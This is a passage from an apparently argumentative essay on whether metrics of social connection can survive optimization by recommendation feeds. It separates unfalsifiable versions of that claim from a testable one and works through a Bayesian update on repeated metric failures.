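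The claim that such metrics fail in principle may or may not be testable, depending on what it means. If it means that no metric can withstand unlimited optimization, no experiment could refute it, because no experiment can optimize a metric without limit. This version of the claim is also close to true of every good, so it can't be a special fact about connection. Aouad and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is completely safe to optimize only if it ranks all possible courses of action in the same order as the true goal. That result applies to fitness as much as to friendship.

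Some people may instead mean that connection produced by design is, by definition, not connection. No experiment could refute that claim, but we also can't use it to predict whether users of an optimized feed will have someone to call if they are hospitalized.

A more useful version of the claim is that no metric of connection can withstand several years of pressure from a real feed. One clear success would refute it, and each failure should make it somewhat more credible. Someone might start out thinking the two views equally likely, and expect a careful nonprofit metric to succeed 40% of the time if the poor-proxy view is right. They should then give the in-principle view a probability of about 63% after one failure and about 93% after five. This assumes the failures are independent, so five failures by teams that all used the same survey question would be much weaker evidence.
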